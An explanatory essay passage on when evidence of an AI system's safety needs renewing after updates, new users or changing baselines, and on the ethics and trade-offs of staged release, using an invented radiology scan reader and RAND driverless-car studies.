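A clean record applies to a particular version of a system, used by particular people in particular conditions. Changing any of these can weaken the evidence, by varying amounts. Rao and colleagues list as an open question what should trigger a new evaluation, so there is no accepted schedule for re-evaluation.

For an update, the developers can first check how often its answers differ from the previous version's. Suppose they run version 2 of the invented scan reader on the 30,000 stored scans that version 1 read without a dangerous misreading, and it gives a different answer on 600. Radiologists need to examine only those 600. If none is a dangerous misreading, version 2 has also read all 30,000 scans without one. This works only if the developers didn't use the scans to train or adjust version 2. If they did, it might do worse on new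 scans than on these. The check also doesn't cover any change in how radiologists respond to the program.

An update that lets an agent send emails or spend money makes new kinds of failure possible, and data from earlier conversations cannot bound the risk of those failures, no matter how much there is.

New users can weaken the evidence even if the program stays the same. A radiologist may recognise an absurd answer that a nurse working alone would accept. Children differ from the adults in the test, and attackers will deliberately look for a system's weak points once they take an interest in it. In each case the developers should treat release to the new group as a new stage, perhaps starting with another silent run.

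The standard a system is judged against can also change. Kalra and Paddock note that US road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A driverless car that matched the 1994 rate would have been about 60% deadlier than human drivers in 2013.

### Is a staged release an experiment on the public?

If a developer releases a system to find out how often it fails, some people will be harmed by failures the developer suspected might happen. Those people may not have agreed to take part. A developer can ask patients for consent, but usually can't ask pedestrians who cross in front of a driverless car.

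One reply is that earlier testing also exposes the public to risk. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Grazebrook (2016) asks whether realistic road tests put people at just as much risk as a well-monitored progressive deployment. This is a reasonable point about cars, but it applies less to the invented scan reader, whose developers can learn a great deal from a silent run that affects nobody's treatment.

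Another reply is that waiting also does harm. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Kalra and Groves that compares release dates for driverless cars in 500 scenarios. In one example, cars 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020 and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators instead wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, 580,000 lives are saved by 2070. Early release saves more lives over the long term in every scenario.

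These results assume that the cars are already safer than human drivers when they go on sale and that they improve with use. Kalra said there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety, which is the difficulty a staged release is meant to address. She also thought the best time to release the cars was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect", because a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry. RAND discloses that her spouse was president of a company developing driverless vehicles, and states that neither he nor his employers influenced the research.

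The comparison with existing practice should still affect where developers set the limit. Suppose a clinic's radiologists make 8 dangerous misreadings in 10,000 scans when working alone, and only 5 when they use the invented scan reader. Under a rule based on 1 in 10,000, the clinic would withdraw a program that helps patients. The clinic would do better to compare the two rates, but that takes a larger trial with a comparison group, because a handful of errors is too few to distinguish a rate of 5 in 10,000 from 8 in 10,000.

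Staged release is easiest to defend when a failure harms few people, somebody notices it quickly and the developers can withdraw the system. Stopping at the first failure doesn't protect people if that failure could kill thousands. For harms of that size, developers would need strong evidence from other sources before the first live stage, such as by demonstrating that the system can't cause them or that independent safeguards would contain it. Without such evidence, even a release to a few users may not be safe enough, since one user could be enough to cause the harm.
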